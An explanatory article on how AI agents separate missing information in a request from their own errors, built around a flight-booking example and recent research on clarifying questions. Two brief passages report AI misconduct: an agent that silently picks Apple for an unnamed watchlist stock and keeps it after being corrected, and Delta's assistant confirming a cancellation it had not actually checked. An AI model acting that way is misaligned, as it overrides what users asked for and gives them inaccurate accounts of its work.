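# Specification Uncertainty, Model Uncertainty and the Value of Clarifying Questions in AI Agents

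## What is an AI agent unsure of when a request is incomplete?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks by operating other software. Agents search databases, edit files, send messages and buy things. People instruct them in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out. For example, someone who types "Book me a flight to London on Friday" hasn't said which of the city's airports to use or which cabin to book. The agent can guess or ask. If it guesses, it may buy the wrong ticket, but if it asks about everything, it becomes tiresome to use. An agent can also fail on a complete request, because the language model makes mistakes. Since 2025, a fair amount of research has focused on distinguishing missing information from model error and on working out which questions are worth a user's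 time.

People already use AI agents to book flights, but the practice is contested. In November 2026, United Airlines announced that it was blocking AI agents from booking for customers. Afar's article on the ban, *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, describes a possible mishap in which an agent buys a nonrefundable ticket to LAN (Lansing, Michigan) for a traveller who wanted LAX (Los Angeles).

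### Tools, calls and readings

A language model by itself only produces text. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are outside software that a developer has described to it in advance. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lists database queries, calls to other programs and computations as typical examples.

A tool call is a structured command that an AI model writes for outside software, consisting of a tool's name and values for its parameters. A parameter is a slot for the call to fill, and its domain is the set of values the slot accepts. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, uses a weather tool as its example. The developer gives the tool a name (`get_weather`), a description in plain English and a list of parameters. The location is required and can be any text, so its domain is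 practically endless. The unit is optional, and its domain has two values, Celsius and Fahrenheit. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model writes a call with the tool's name and the location, and the developer's program runs it.

For the London flight, suppose the agent has a tool named `book_flight` with four parameters. (The traveller's account supplies the departure airport and the payment card.)

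| Parameter | Domain | Required? | What the request settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| airport | Heathrow, Gatwick | yes | only that it is in London |
| date | any calendar date | yes | Friday |
| cabin | economy, business, first | yes | nothing |
| seat | window, middle, aisle | no | nothing |

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a simulated travel system with a similar `book_flight` tool, which has six required parameters: a payment card, a date, a departure airport, an arrival airport, a cabin class with the same three values, and a cost.

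A candidate call is one possible reading of the request as a tool call, perhaps with some parameters still unknown. Here are two for the London request:

```
book_flight(airport=Heathrow, date=2026-12-11, cabin=economy, seat=unknown)
book_flight(airport=Gatwick, date=2026-12-11, cabin=unknown, seat=unknown)
```

Suri and colleagues define a candidate as a function $c:\Theta\to D\cup\{\bot\}$, where $\Theta$ is the tool's set of parameters, $D$ contains their domains, and $\bot$ means "unspecified".

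If the agent leaves the optional seat to the airline, the request has six complete readings, one for each combination of two airports and three cabins. The number of readings depends on the domains as much as on the wording. In another example from Suri and colleagues, a user asks an agent to call Alex from work. The contact list has two people named Alex, but only one has a work number, so only one reading is possible and asking "Which Alex?" would waste the user's time.

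### How the booking can fail

Say the traveller sends the message on Monday 7 December 2026, so that Friday is the 11th.

A traveller with a meeting in Brighton asks an agent to book a flight. The traveller wants to land at Gatwick, which is much closer to Brighton than Heathrow, but nothing in the request points to either airport, and the agent books Heathrow. Specification uncertainty is this kind of uncertainty about what the user wants when the request leaves it open. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) calls it underspecification uncertainty and attributes it to users providing too little information, so even a model with enough training to do any task correctly would face it.

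Language models often fill gaps in a request without telling the user. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist but did not name the company. The agent chose Apple and added it. When the user then named Zeta Corp, the agent added that too and left Apple on the list. In July 2026, Anthropic still warned developers in a guide that its smaller Haiku models "may infer missing parameters", but the current version of the guide no longer has the warning.

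Now suppose the traveller does ask for Gatwick and economy, but the agent enters the wrong date, 12 December, which is a Saturday. The request was complete, so this error illustrates model uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the model's own predictions are right, even when the request is fully stated. Dates are a plausible place for it to show up. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes a set of date problems on the grounds that month boundaries, leap years and weekdays involve too many special cases for reliable mental arithmetic. *Clarify the User or Verify the World* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports another instance, in which an airline agent searched for a return flight with the origin and destination swapped.

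An ambiguous request could also lead to the same wrong date. If the traveller had written "on Friday" on a Friday morning, they could have meant that day or a week later, and the fault would be in the specification.

World uncertainty consists of missing facts that the agent can look up with its tools instead of asking the user. When an agent books a flight, these include seat availability, fares, the airline's rules on changes and the traveller's booking number. An agent that has the right airport, date and cabin can still choose a full flight if it doesn't check for seats. Asking the traveller wouldn't help, since the traveller almost certainly doesn't know whether the flight is full.

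The outcome alone may not show which of these went wrong. *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (View from the Wing, August 2026) describes a passenger who asked Delta's AI assistant to cancel the outbound half of a round trip and keep the flight home. The assistant confirmed this, but the refund record listed both flights. Her request seems to have been clear enough. The blogger guesses that both flights were on one ticket, which Delta would have had to reissue, and that the assistant described the intended result without checking the actual one. If so, a model error and an unchecked fact both contributed, but the guess rests on one customer's screenshots.

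The cause of an agent's doubt before it acts can be just as hard to identify. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that reports low confidence. The cause may be that the shop stocks many similar products, or that the user typed "find me a shirt" without giving a colour or size.

The paired terms specification uncertainty and model uncertainty come from Suri and colleagues, whose method ranks the questions an agent could ask by how much the answers would help it choose the right call. In the 2026 version, they describe specification uncertainty as "what the user wants" and model uncertainty as "what the LLM predicts" (LLM stands for large language model).

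Other researchers divide the ground a little differently. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, who also use a flight-booking agent as their example, write the total uncertainty of an agent's run as a sum:

$$U(\text{run}) = U(E_0,O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[\,U(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1}) + U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)\,\big]$$

$U$ is a measure of uncertainty such as entropy, which increases as probabilities are spread more evenly. $E_0$ and $O_0$ are the task and the user's opening request. At turn $i$, $A_i$ is the agent's action, $O_i$ is the observation that follows, and $E_i$ is the state of the conversation and the database. The opening term is close to specification uncertainty, and the term for actions is roughly model uncertainty. The term for observations is broader than world uncertainty because observations include user replies as well as database results.

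### Beliefs, and what an answer does to them

A belief is the set of probabilities that the agent gives to the possible readings of the request. Suppose the traveller's past trips lead the agent to put 0.6 on Heathrow and 0.4 on Gatwick, and 0.7 on economy, 0.2 on business and 0.1 on first. If the agent treats the cabin as unrelated to the airport, it can multiply these probabilities, so Heathrow in economy gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The table shows this starting belief for all six readings and the updated belief after each of two possible replies.

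| Reading | Before asking | After "Gatwick" | After "not business class" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heathrow, economy | 0.42 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Heathrow, business | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Heathrow, first | 0.06 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Gatwick, economy | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Gatwick, business | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Gatwick, first | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In both cases, the agent removes the readings that the reply rules out and scales up the rest until their probabilities add up to 1. "Gatwick" leaves three readings with a total of 0.40, so the agent divides each by 0.40. Suri and colleagues use the reply "not business class" to show how an answer can shrink a domain without picking a value from it. That reply leaves four readings with a total of 0.80. Heathrow still has a probability of 0.6 afterward, because in this belief the airport doesn't depend on the cabin.

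Real replies are often less decisive. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, treat a clarifying exchange as a Bayesian update, and the general rule for that is

$$P(\text{reading}\mid\text{reply}) \propto P(\text{reading})\times P(\text{reply}\mid\text{reading}).$$

Say the agent asks about the airport and the traveller replies, "I'm staying near Paddington", a station with a direct train to Heathrow. The agent reckons that half of the travellers who want Heathrow would reply like this, and a quarter of those who want Gatwick. Heathrow then gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and Gatwick 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, which scale up to 0.75 and 0.25. The traveller has replied and the agent still can't be sure. (The replies in the table are the special case where the probability of the reply is 1 for some readings and 0 for the others.)

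These numbers are unrelated to whether Friday's flight has seats. They could also be wrong if the model's inferences from the past trips are wrong.

### Act, ask or look up

At each step, the agent can act on the information it has, ask the user, or look something up. Li and colleagues build their agent around these same options, which they call act, clarify and verify.

A sensible agent handling the London request might first check the traveller's account, in case past trips settle the airport. They don't quite settle it, so the agent asks whether the traveller wants Heathrow or Gatwick, and which cabin. The traveller says Gatwick, economy. The agent looks up Friday's flights, finds one with free seats and books it. If every Gatwick flight on Friday is full, the request has a new gap, since only the traveller can say whether Thursday evening would do or Heathrow would be better.

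Li and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to move to a later flight. An agent that only asks questions learns what the customer prefers, but then asks for a ticket number that its tools could have retrieved, and the task stalls. An agent that only looks things up retrieves the reservation and the list of flights, but books the wrong flight because it never finds out what the customer means by "later". The agent that succeeds asks about the preference, then checks availability and the rules.

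The system finds out what the user wants before it looks anything up, because which facts are useful may depend on that. This makes sense for seat availability, since there is no point in checking Gatwick flights for someone who wants Heathrow. It makes less sense for the choice of airport, which the system might have found in the user's account without asking.

Asking for permission is different from asking for information. When the Afar writer had Google's Gemini agent find a flight from Washington to Cancún, the agent filled in the forms, then stopped to ask whether to make the purchase. It already had the route, the dates and the bag rules. Li and colleagues count confirmations required by company policy as part of acting.

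Li and colleagues sorted 19,022 steps from logs of τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, by where the missing information was. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, drafted the labels, and the researchers corrected them by hand. They placed the missing information in the world for 89.1% of steps and with the user for 10.9%. The world category also includes the model's own mistakes, though. In 2,356 steps the agent needed to check the values in a tool call, as with the reversed return flight, and in 1,751 it needed to check a calculation, such as one where it arrived at $255 and the tool's figure was $305. Those steps make up about 22% of the total and look more like model uncertainty. Plain look-ups, where the agent needed to identify a customer or booking, check its current state or find a rule, account for 10,914 steps, or 57%. In another 645 steps, the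 agent asked the user a question it could have answered with its tools. A help desk keeps most of the information it needs in a database, so the user's share would probably be larger for an agent that drafts speeches or plans holidays.

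## Why keep uncertainty about the request apart from uncertainty about the model?

Specification uncertainty and model uncertainty can give an agent the same chance of making a mistake, but the remedy for one does little for the other. Suppose a traveller asks for a flight to London on Friday 29 January 2027 without naming an airport. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to Heathrow and 0.4 to Gatwick, booking Heathrow has a 60% chance of being right. Another traveller asks for a flight to Gatwick on "the last Friday in January", and the agent's model works out the date without a calendar. If it gets dates like this right 60% of the time, this booking also has a 60% chance of being right.

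Asking "Heathrow or Gatwick?" solves the problem for the traveller who didn't name an airport, but it doesn't help the one who did, whose booking needs an agent that checks a calendar. The table gives the chance of a correct booking for these two requests, for a request with neither problem and for one with both. It assumes that the traveller's answer and the calendar are always right and that the two errors are independent, so the chance with both problems is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

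| Request | Model | Book now | Ask about airport, then book | Check date, then book | Fitting action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | reliable | 1 | 1 | 1 | book |
| airport missing | reliable | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | ask the traveller |
| complete | unreliable | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | check with a tool, or pass the task to a stronger model or a person |
| airport missing | unreliable | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.6 | ask and check |

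World uncertainty can come on top of any of these.

When both problems occur, it may be better to bring in a stronger model before asking anything, because the model also writes the question. A model that misreads requests may ask about something the traveller has already said. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a test in which the best model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, told ambiguous questions from clear ones with 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Human annotators found only 53% of the follow-up questions helpful. That model is very old, but some agents still run on small models.

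### What an answer can't fix, and what a better model can't guess

The agent learns what the user wants from their answer, but the answer doesn't make a model that is bad at dates any better at them. The user may catch the model's mistake, for example if the agent asks "Shall I book Saturday 30 January?" and the date is wrong. But then the user is doing the agent's checking, and they can't catch an error they never see, such as a misread fare rule.

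Running the model again can reduce uncertainty about the model but not about the request. If the model occasionally gets dates wrong, the agent can run it several times and take the most common answer. But if the model picks Heathrow in all of a hundred runs, the agent has learned that the model tends to pick Heathrow and still doesn't know which airport this traveller wants.

Some evidence for this comes from question answering. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), researchers used a stronger model to label whether a weaker one was unsure of an answer because of an ambiguous question, a gap in its own knowledge, or both. When they clarified the questions, the weaker model's uncertainty fell most for the ambiguous ones (by 67% in one test of Llama3-8B-Instruct and by 28% in one of GPT-3.5) and only modestly for the knowledge gaps. The modest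 drop makes sense, since a clearer question can also help a model find what it knows.

Matsnev tested agents in a simulated online shop, deleting details such as colour and material from half of the shopping instructions. Agents that asked for clarification of an incomplete instruction received the complete original. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 asked for clarification of 83% of the incomplete instructions but completed only 19% of all tasks. So in most of its failures, it had the full instruction and still bought the wrong thing or nothing.

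*AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks in which part of the instructions is missing or ambiguous. When that part was a constraint on how to do the task, agents completed only 2.1 percentage points fewer tasks than with full instructions, but their compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. When the constraint was missing altogether, every completed run broke it. When the gap was in the background information, agents used about 66,600 more tokens (the word fragments that models process), presumably because they went looking for what was missing, but they did not succeed more often.

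These failures are hard to see from a single confidence score. Low confidence may mean a hard task or an incomplete request, as in Matsnev's example of the shirt. Matsnev adds that an agent may instead pick one reading of an incomplete request and report high confidence, and nobody notices the mistake until later. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 papers, also concludes that a method that combines both kinds of uncertainty into one number can't identify the right response by itself.

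Using many responses instead of one score doesn't necessarily separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suri and colleagues describe methods that sample a model's responses to a request and apply a rule to decide which of them indicate ambiguity. The result depends on the model's capabilities, so the estimate mixes uncertainty about the request with uncertainty about the model. Suri and colleagues say their own method separates the two cleanly, although it also relies on the model's judgments.

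### Reducible or irreducible?

Statisticians often divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible, like the roll of a die, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that this division breaks down for agents that can ask questions. If they are right, we can't simply treat specification uncertainty as aleatoric and model uncertainty as epistemic.

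Let $x_t$ be the conversation up to time $t$ and $Y$ the airport that the traveller wants. If $x_t$ doesn't mention an airport, no amount of training would let a model infer $Y$ from it, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. On this view, a follow-up question replaces $x_t$ with a longer conversation, $x_{t+1}$, which has less uncertainty, rather than reducing the uncertainty given $x_t$. But the agent could ask at time $t$, and the answer would reveal $Y$, so one can equally call the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic.

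Kirchhof and colleagues add an argument that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen made about engineering models in 2009. On that account, uncertainty is epistemic as long as someone intends to reduce it. It becomes aleatoric when the agent decides to stop asking, and epistemic again if the agent thinks of another question. The labels therefore reflect the modeller's intentions more than the uncertainty itself.

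The definitions conflict even without a conversation. Suppose a model has concluded that a coin always lands heads or always lands tails, but doesn't know which. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be if the term means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it means the number of possibilities, because only two are left. The two kinds of uncertainty can also be hard to measure separately in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which scores designed to measure them had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. An agent gains little from having both scores when they rise and fall together this closely.

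They propose underspecification as a category of its own, with two forms. Task underspecification means that the agent doesn't know what sort of job the user has in mind. In a slightly simplified form of their notation, the probability of an output $y$ given the conversation $x$ is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{\text{tasks}}P(y\mid \text{task})\,P(\text{task}\mid x).$$

If someone types only "London, Friday", they may want a flight, a hotel or a weather forecast, and $P(\text{task}\mid x)$ is spread across all of these. Context underspecification means that the task is clear but a detail is missing. "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries. Kirchhof and colleagues report an earlier finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries have ambiguities like this. (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy use "specification uncertainty" differently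 in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), for a designer's uncertainty about how to write down preferences that the designer already has.)

Kirchhof and colleagues reject the old pair of labels, but they say that underspecification and a lack of knowledge need different treatment. They still find the old terms useful for describing how models are trained, as long as researchers define them.

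One reply is to classify uncertainty by who or what could resolve it instead of by whether it is reducible, as Li and colleagues do when they separate the user from the world. The traveller can say which airport they want both before and after the agent stops asking, so this label doesn't change during the conversation. The split also keeps the agent from asking the user about every doubt, which matters because most missing facts in customer-service tasks are in the world.

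The researchers disagree much more about names than about remedies. Li and colleagues call user-side gaps aleatoric, but only to label where the information is. Lin and colleagues also call an underspecified instruction aleatoric, and recommend clarification. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) calls the same gap epistemic because a question can reduce it, and criticises an earlier method for calling it aleatoric and then recommending that the system ask. All three groups would have the agent ask about the airport.

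Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment could reduce. One can measure how much of an agent's doubt comes from the request by adding different clarifications and seeing how much more consistent the answers become. Varying the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, shows how much comes from the model. Under this definition, whether doubt about the request counts as epistemic can change when the agent gains or loses the ability to ask. They acknowledge that someone has to think of each source of uncertainty in advance and that the experiments may be expensive.

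Sorting gaps by who can resolve them also leaves some cases unclear. Some gaps have more than one possible source, such as the airport, which the agent might learn from past trips or from the user. Others have none. Kirchhof and colleagues note that users may not know the missing detail themselves. For example, someone booking for a colleague may not know whether the colleague is entitled to business class. The agent then has to pick a default, or a ticket that the colleague can change.

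### How much depends on the reader

A harder objection is that the two kinds of uncertainty aren't independent. Suppose the agent can see the traveller's Brighton meeting in their calendar. A strong model would infer that the traveller probably prefers Gatwick, though nobody said so, while a weaker one would miss the connection and still lean towards Heathrow. The request and the calendar are the same in both cases, so how much the request leaves open seems to depend on the model reading it.

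People often use context to fill in what a message leaves out. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), participants in a time-critical task received alerts that named a problem without its exact location. Someone relying on the message alone would have picked a correct location 29.0% of the time. The participants' first click was correct in 793 of 855 cases (92.7%), because they also used what they knew about the situation. Such inferences depend on the listener knowing the particular speaker's context and preferences, according to research summarised in *Natural Language Should Not Fully Replace Formal Languages* (2026). A new assistant, human or AI, lacks much of this knowledge.

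Language models can fill in some gaps, but unreliably. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three kinds of application, for example that a trip adviser should warn about the weather. The researchers left some requirements out of the instructions and checked whether models met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The figure was 44.7% for o3-mini, the strongest of the three models, so stronger models do infer more. But the models did best on formatting (70.7%), where most users want much the same thing, and worst on requirements that apply only in certain situations (22.9%).

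The guesses also changed from one version of a model to the next. When the instructions didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it after an update. Accuracy fell by up to 19% as Yang and colleagues added requirements to the instructions, so filling every gap in a request can make the model less reliable at carrying it out.

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, build the reader into their definitions. They use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has the answer Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The set of all correct answers to a question $x$ is $\mathcal{W}(x)$, and its size is what they call world ambiguity (which has nothing to do with world uncertainty). The set available to a particular model is

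$$\mathcal{M}(x)=\{\,y\in\mathcal{W}(x): p(y\mid x)>0\,\},$$

where $p$ is the model's own probability for an answer, and in practice they ignore negligible probabilities. For a model that has only learned about the 2016 film, $\mathcal{W}$ has two members and $\mathcal{M}$ has one. Tang and colleagues found that larger models tend to cover more of the valid answers, though even the strongest one they tested fell well short of the full set.

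They argue that the right response depends on $\mathcal{M}$. A model that knows both films should recognise that either answer commits it to one of them, while a model that knows only one has no alternative to offer. That fairly describes what the model can do, but a user who wanted the 1967 film could still get a confident answer about the other one. Tools can help because, for example, `book_flight` lists Gatwick as a possible value whether or not the model would have thought of it.

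To keep the two kinds apart, one can measure specification uncertainty against an ideal reader. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) uses this approach, defining the uncertainty due to ambiguity as what remains for an optimal model when it doesn't have the clarification. Let $P^*$ be the belief of an ideal reader who sees exactly what the agent sees, and let $q$ be the agent's own belief. A standard identity from information theory then gives

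$$-\sum_{r}P^*(r)\log_2 q(r)\;=\;H(P^*)\;+\;\sum_{r}P^*(r)\log_2\frac{P^*(r)}{q(r)},$$

where $r$ runs over the readings of the request and $H$ is entropy. The left side is the agent's average surprise on learning the true reading. The entropy $H(P^*)$ is the part that the request leaves open for anyone with this information. The last term is the agent's shortfall as a reader. It is zero if the agent's belief matches the ideal one, and it belongs to model uncertainty.

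For the Brighton trip, suppose that the ideal reader gives Gatwick a probability of 0.9 and the agent gives it 0.4. The request then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty (an even choice between two readings would be 1 bit), and the agent's shortfall is 0.79 bits. The agent can't separate the two because it only has its own belief, whose entropy of 0.97 bits makes the request seem almost evenly ambiguous. It may therefore ask a question that it could have answered from the calendar. If an agent never considers Gatwick, its belief has an entropy of 0 and it finds nothing to ask about.

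The ideal reader is defined relative to the information it has. Without access to the calendar, even an ideal reader has little reason to favour Gatwick, so giving an agent more context can reduce specification uncertainty without changing the request or the model. Researchers can't consult an ideal reader, so they need substitutes. *LHAW* (2026), a method for deliberately making complete tasks incomplete, scores each removable detail for how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. A detail that is critical and hard to guess is a reasonable stand-in for something only the user can supply.

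## How can the two kinds of uncertainty be measured separately?

A simple way to estimate a language model's uncertainty about a request is to run it several times and see whether its answers agree. This gives a single number, which can be the same whether the request is incomplete or the model is unreliable. To separate the two causes, researchers either have the model work through several interpretations of the request and compare the results, or tell it to report a separate uncertainty score for each cause.

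### Why disagreement between answers isn't enough

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced a well-known measure of disagreement, semantic entropy, in 2023. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure as sampling several responses, grouping those that mean the same thing and calculating the entropy of the groups.

For the traveller who named no airport, ten drafts of the tool call might give Heathrow six times and Gatwick four times. For the one who wants Gatwick on the last Friday in January, they might give 29 January six times and 22 January four times. The entropy is the same for both, so it can't tell the agent which problem it has:

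$$-0.6\log_2 0.6-0.4\log_2 0.4=0.97\text{ bits}$$

Agreement can also mislead. The entropy is zero if the model always picks Heathrow, and also if it always makes the same mistake. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question wrongly five times out of five, so the answer looks reliable when judged by semantic entropy.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how much this matters. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. Each set has one question with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one that lacks a key detail, so nobody could answer it without asking for clarification. They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models by how well each score picked out the answers to reject. On their scale, 0 is no better than rejecting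 answers at random and 1 is perfect.

All 16 scores did worse once the questions involved uncertainty from anything besides gaps in the model's knowledge. Semantic entropy fell from 0.589 on the questions with one right answer to 0.444 after the researchers mixed in the ambiguous ones. Semantic density, the best score on the single-answer questions, fell from 0.644 to 0.427. Goloburda and colleagues also found that questions with many good answers and ambiguous questions cause opposite errors. When a question asks for any desert animal, for example, the model's answers vary and it looks unsure for no good reason. An ambiguous question may instead lead the model to settle on one reading and look sure when it shouldn't.

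### Varying the request instead of the model

Before large language models, a standard way to separate sources of uncertainty was to train several versions of a model and compare them. If each version is confident but they disagree, the uncertainty comes from the models. Training several versions of a large language model is too expensive, so *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the model fixed and varies the request instead.

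In their method, a language model first writes several clarified versions of the request. For "Who is the president of this country?", one version adds that the country is the US, and others name other countries. The model under test then answers each version several times (ten in their experiments), and the researchers group answers with the same meaning. For an agent, the answer is its next tool call and each clarified version is a possible goal, so the split is

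$$H(\text{action})=I(\text{action};\text{goal})+H(\text{action}\mid\text{goal}).$$

$H(\text{action})$ is the entropy of the calls pooled across all the versions. $H(\text{action}\mid\text{goal})$ is the entropy within each version, averaged over the versions, and it measures the uncertainty that remains after the goal is clear. $I(\text{action};\text{goal})$ is the first quantity minus the second. This difference is large when the versions lead to different calls and zero when they all lead to the same probabilities.

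Suppose an agent is about to search for flights with a tool that takes only an airport and a date. The traveller hasn't named an airport and is equally likely to want Heathrow or Gatwick. Under either reading, the model is certain to search the airport the traveller wants, so the entropy within each reading is zero. Across both readings, the calls split evenly, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. All of this uncertainty comes from disagreement between the readings, so the agent should ask which airport the traveller wants.

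Now take the traveller who wants Gatwick on the last Friday in January but hasn't said whether to book economy or business. The model is split evenly between 22 and 29 January, whichever cabin the traveller wants. The pooled calls again have an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each reading by itself, so the disagreement between readings is zero. The agent should check the date. (The missing cabin doesn't show up because it makes no difference to the search. It will matter when the agent books.)

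| Problem | Calls under one reading | Calls under the other | Total | Between readings | Within readings | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| airport missing | Heathrow 1 | Gatwick 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | ask |
| model unsure of date | 22 Jan 0.5, 29 Jan 0.5 | 22 Jan 0.5, 29 Jan 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | check |
| both | Heathrow, 0.5 on each date | Gatwick, 0.5 on each date | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | ask and check |

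Hou and colleagues tested on GPT-3.5 whether the disagreement score distinguishes ambiguous questions from clear ones. They measured the chance that a score ranks a random ambiguous question above a random clear one, so guessing gives 50%. On a set of real search queries, the disagreement score reached 71.7% and semantic entropy 54.9%. They also approximated the older approach by giving the same model different worked examples in its instructions. The resulting score averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions.

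The result depends heavily on the clarifications. When the researchers used the dataset's own clarifications instead of model-written ones, the figure rose from 71.7% to 89.8%. A poor set of readings can make the split wrong in two ways. If every reading the model thinks of has the traveller landing at Heathrow, the disagreement is zero and the agent books without asking. If the readings only reword the request ("a flight to London at the end of the week"), the choice between airports stays open within each one. The formula then counts a gap in the request as model uncertainty, and the agent looks for an answer that only the traveller has.

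Hou and colleagues say that the term for doubt within readings estimates the model's uncertainty only if ambiguity is the sole source of irreducible variation. If a traveller doesn't care where they sit, the model may pick a window seat in one run and an aisle seat in the next. That variation is harmless, but it raises the estimate of the model's uncertainty.

### Do the scores hold up elsewhere?

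Tang and colleagues tested how well Hou's method and three rivals detect ambiguity. They counted a question as ambiguous for a model only if the model could correctly answer at least two of its readings. With these labels, most of the rivals did about as well as guessing, although earlier work had found that they detect ambiguity well when the labels ignore what the model knows.

Tang and colleagues propose asking the model several times to list every plausible answer to the original question. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it, then answers that question from scratch. The method keeps the answer only if the model reliably gives it again. If two or more answers remain, the model should ask the user which reading they meant. If one remains, it should give that answer, and if none does, it should decline to answer. The check removes many invented answers,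 but a false answer that the model gives consistently will pass. With larger models, asking once for all plausible answers worked surprisingly well.

Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, applied a similar split to medical databases at the drug company Bayer. Researchers there type questions in English, and a language model turns them into database queries. A question such as "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" could refer to the patients' age now or their age at diagnosis. The system writes several interpretations of each question and several queries for each interpretation. It then calculates an ambiguity score from how much the interpretations differ in meaning, and an instability score from how much the results vary in ways the interpretations don't explain.

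They divided 2,180 answers from five models into four groups of roughly equal size, using the median of each score as the cut-off.

| Ambiguity | Instability | Recommended response | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | answer | 1.5% |
| high | low | ask for clarification | 3.3% |
| low | high | have a person review the query | 3.8% |
| high | high | clarify and review | 8.9% |

The last group contained 48 of the 95 errors, so reviewing that group, a quarter of the answers, would catch about half of the errors. However, the instability score predicted errors no better than the entropy of all the results pooled together (0.648 against 0.687 on the same kind of ranking test, a difference that could be chance). In an earlier test, where the researchers prepared the readings in advance, instability was the better predictor (0.762 against 0.600), which is another sign that the readings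 are the weak point.

The table also doesn't show that the recommended responses work. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi tried rewriting the questions automatically to settle the ambiguities. Accuracy rose from 94.7% to 95.4% in one setup and fell from 96.9% to 95.6% in another. But the system chose an interpretation for the user, and an answer from the user might have helped more.

Neither score detects errors that a model makes consistently. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi suspect that most errors by Google's Gemini 3 Pro are of this kind, as its instability score predicted its mistakes poorly. If that is typical of strong models, the within-reading term will become less useful as models improve.

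### Turning the split into a choice

PROUR, Li and colleagues' system for choosing between acting, asking and looking things up, calculates the two terms at every step of an agent's work. A language model (Qwen3-8B in the main experiments) writes five guesses at what the user wants, each without seeing the others, and then proposes four tool calls for each guess. PROUR discards the calls that don't fit the tool's definition and merges duplicates. The model then gives each remaining call a probability under each guess, based on how likely it would be to write that call. The formula turns these five sets of probabilities into a score for disagreement between the guesses and a score for uncertainty within them.

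The rule for choosing is

$$\text{mode}=\begin{cases}\text{ask the user} & \text{if disagreement}>0.25\\ \text{look it up} & \text{if disagreement}\le 0.25\text{ and doubt within guesses}>0.20\\ \text{act} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

PROUR would ask the traveller who named no airport which one they meant, and look up the date for the traveller who wants the last Friday in January. If a request had both problems, it would ask first. The look-up can only read data, so it can't change a booking by accident.

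The threshold for asking is low. If four of the five guesses lead to Heathrow and one leads to Gatwick, with no doubt within any of them, the disagreement is 0.72 bits (0.50 with natural logarithms), so PROUR asks even though only one guess differs.

Li and colleagues chose the thresholds using 240 steps from the shop half of τ-bench. GPT-5.5 labelled each step as one where the agent should act, ask or look something up, and the researchers corrected the labels by hand. They then tried every pair of thresholds between 0 and 0.8, in increments of 0.01, and kept the pair whose choices best matched the labels. On 240 new steps from the airline half, PROUR had an F1 score of 74.0%, averaged over the three choices, compared with 54.2% when the researchers simply told the same model to pick one of the three. F1 combines precision, the share of the agent's choices of a given kind that are right,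 with recall, the share of steps calling for that choice where the agent makes it.

The steps used for tuning probably made PROUR ask the user too often. Of the 150 tuning steps that involved some uncertainty, 60 (40%) called for a question to the user, compared with only 10.9% in the researchers' much larger classification of τ-bench steps.

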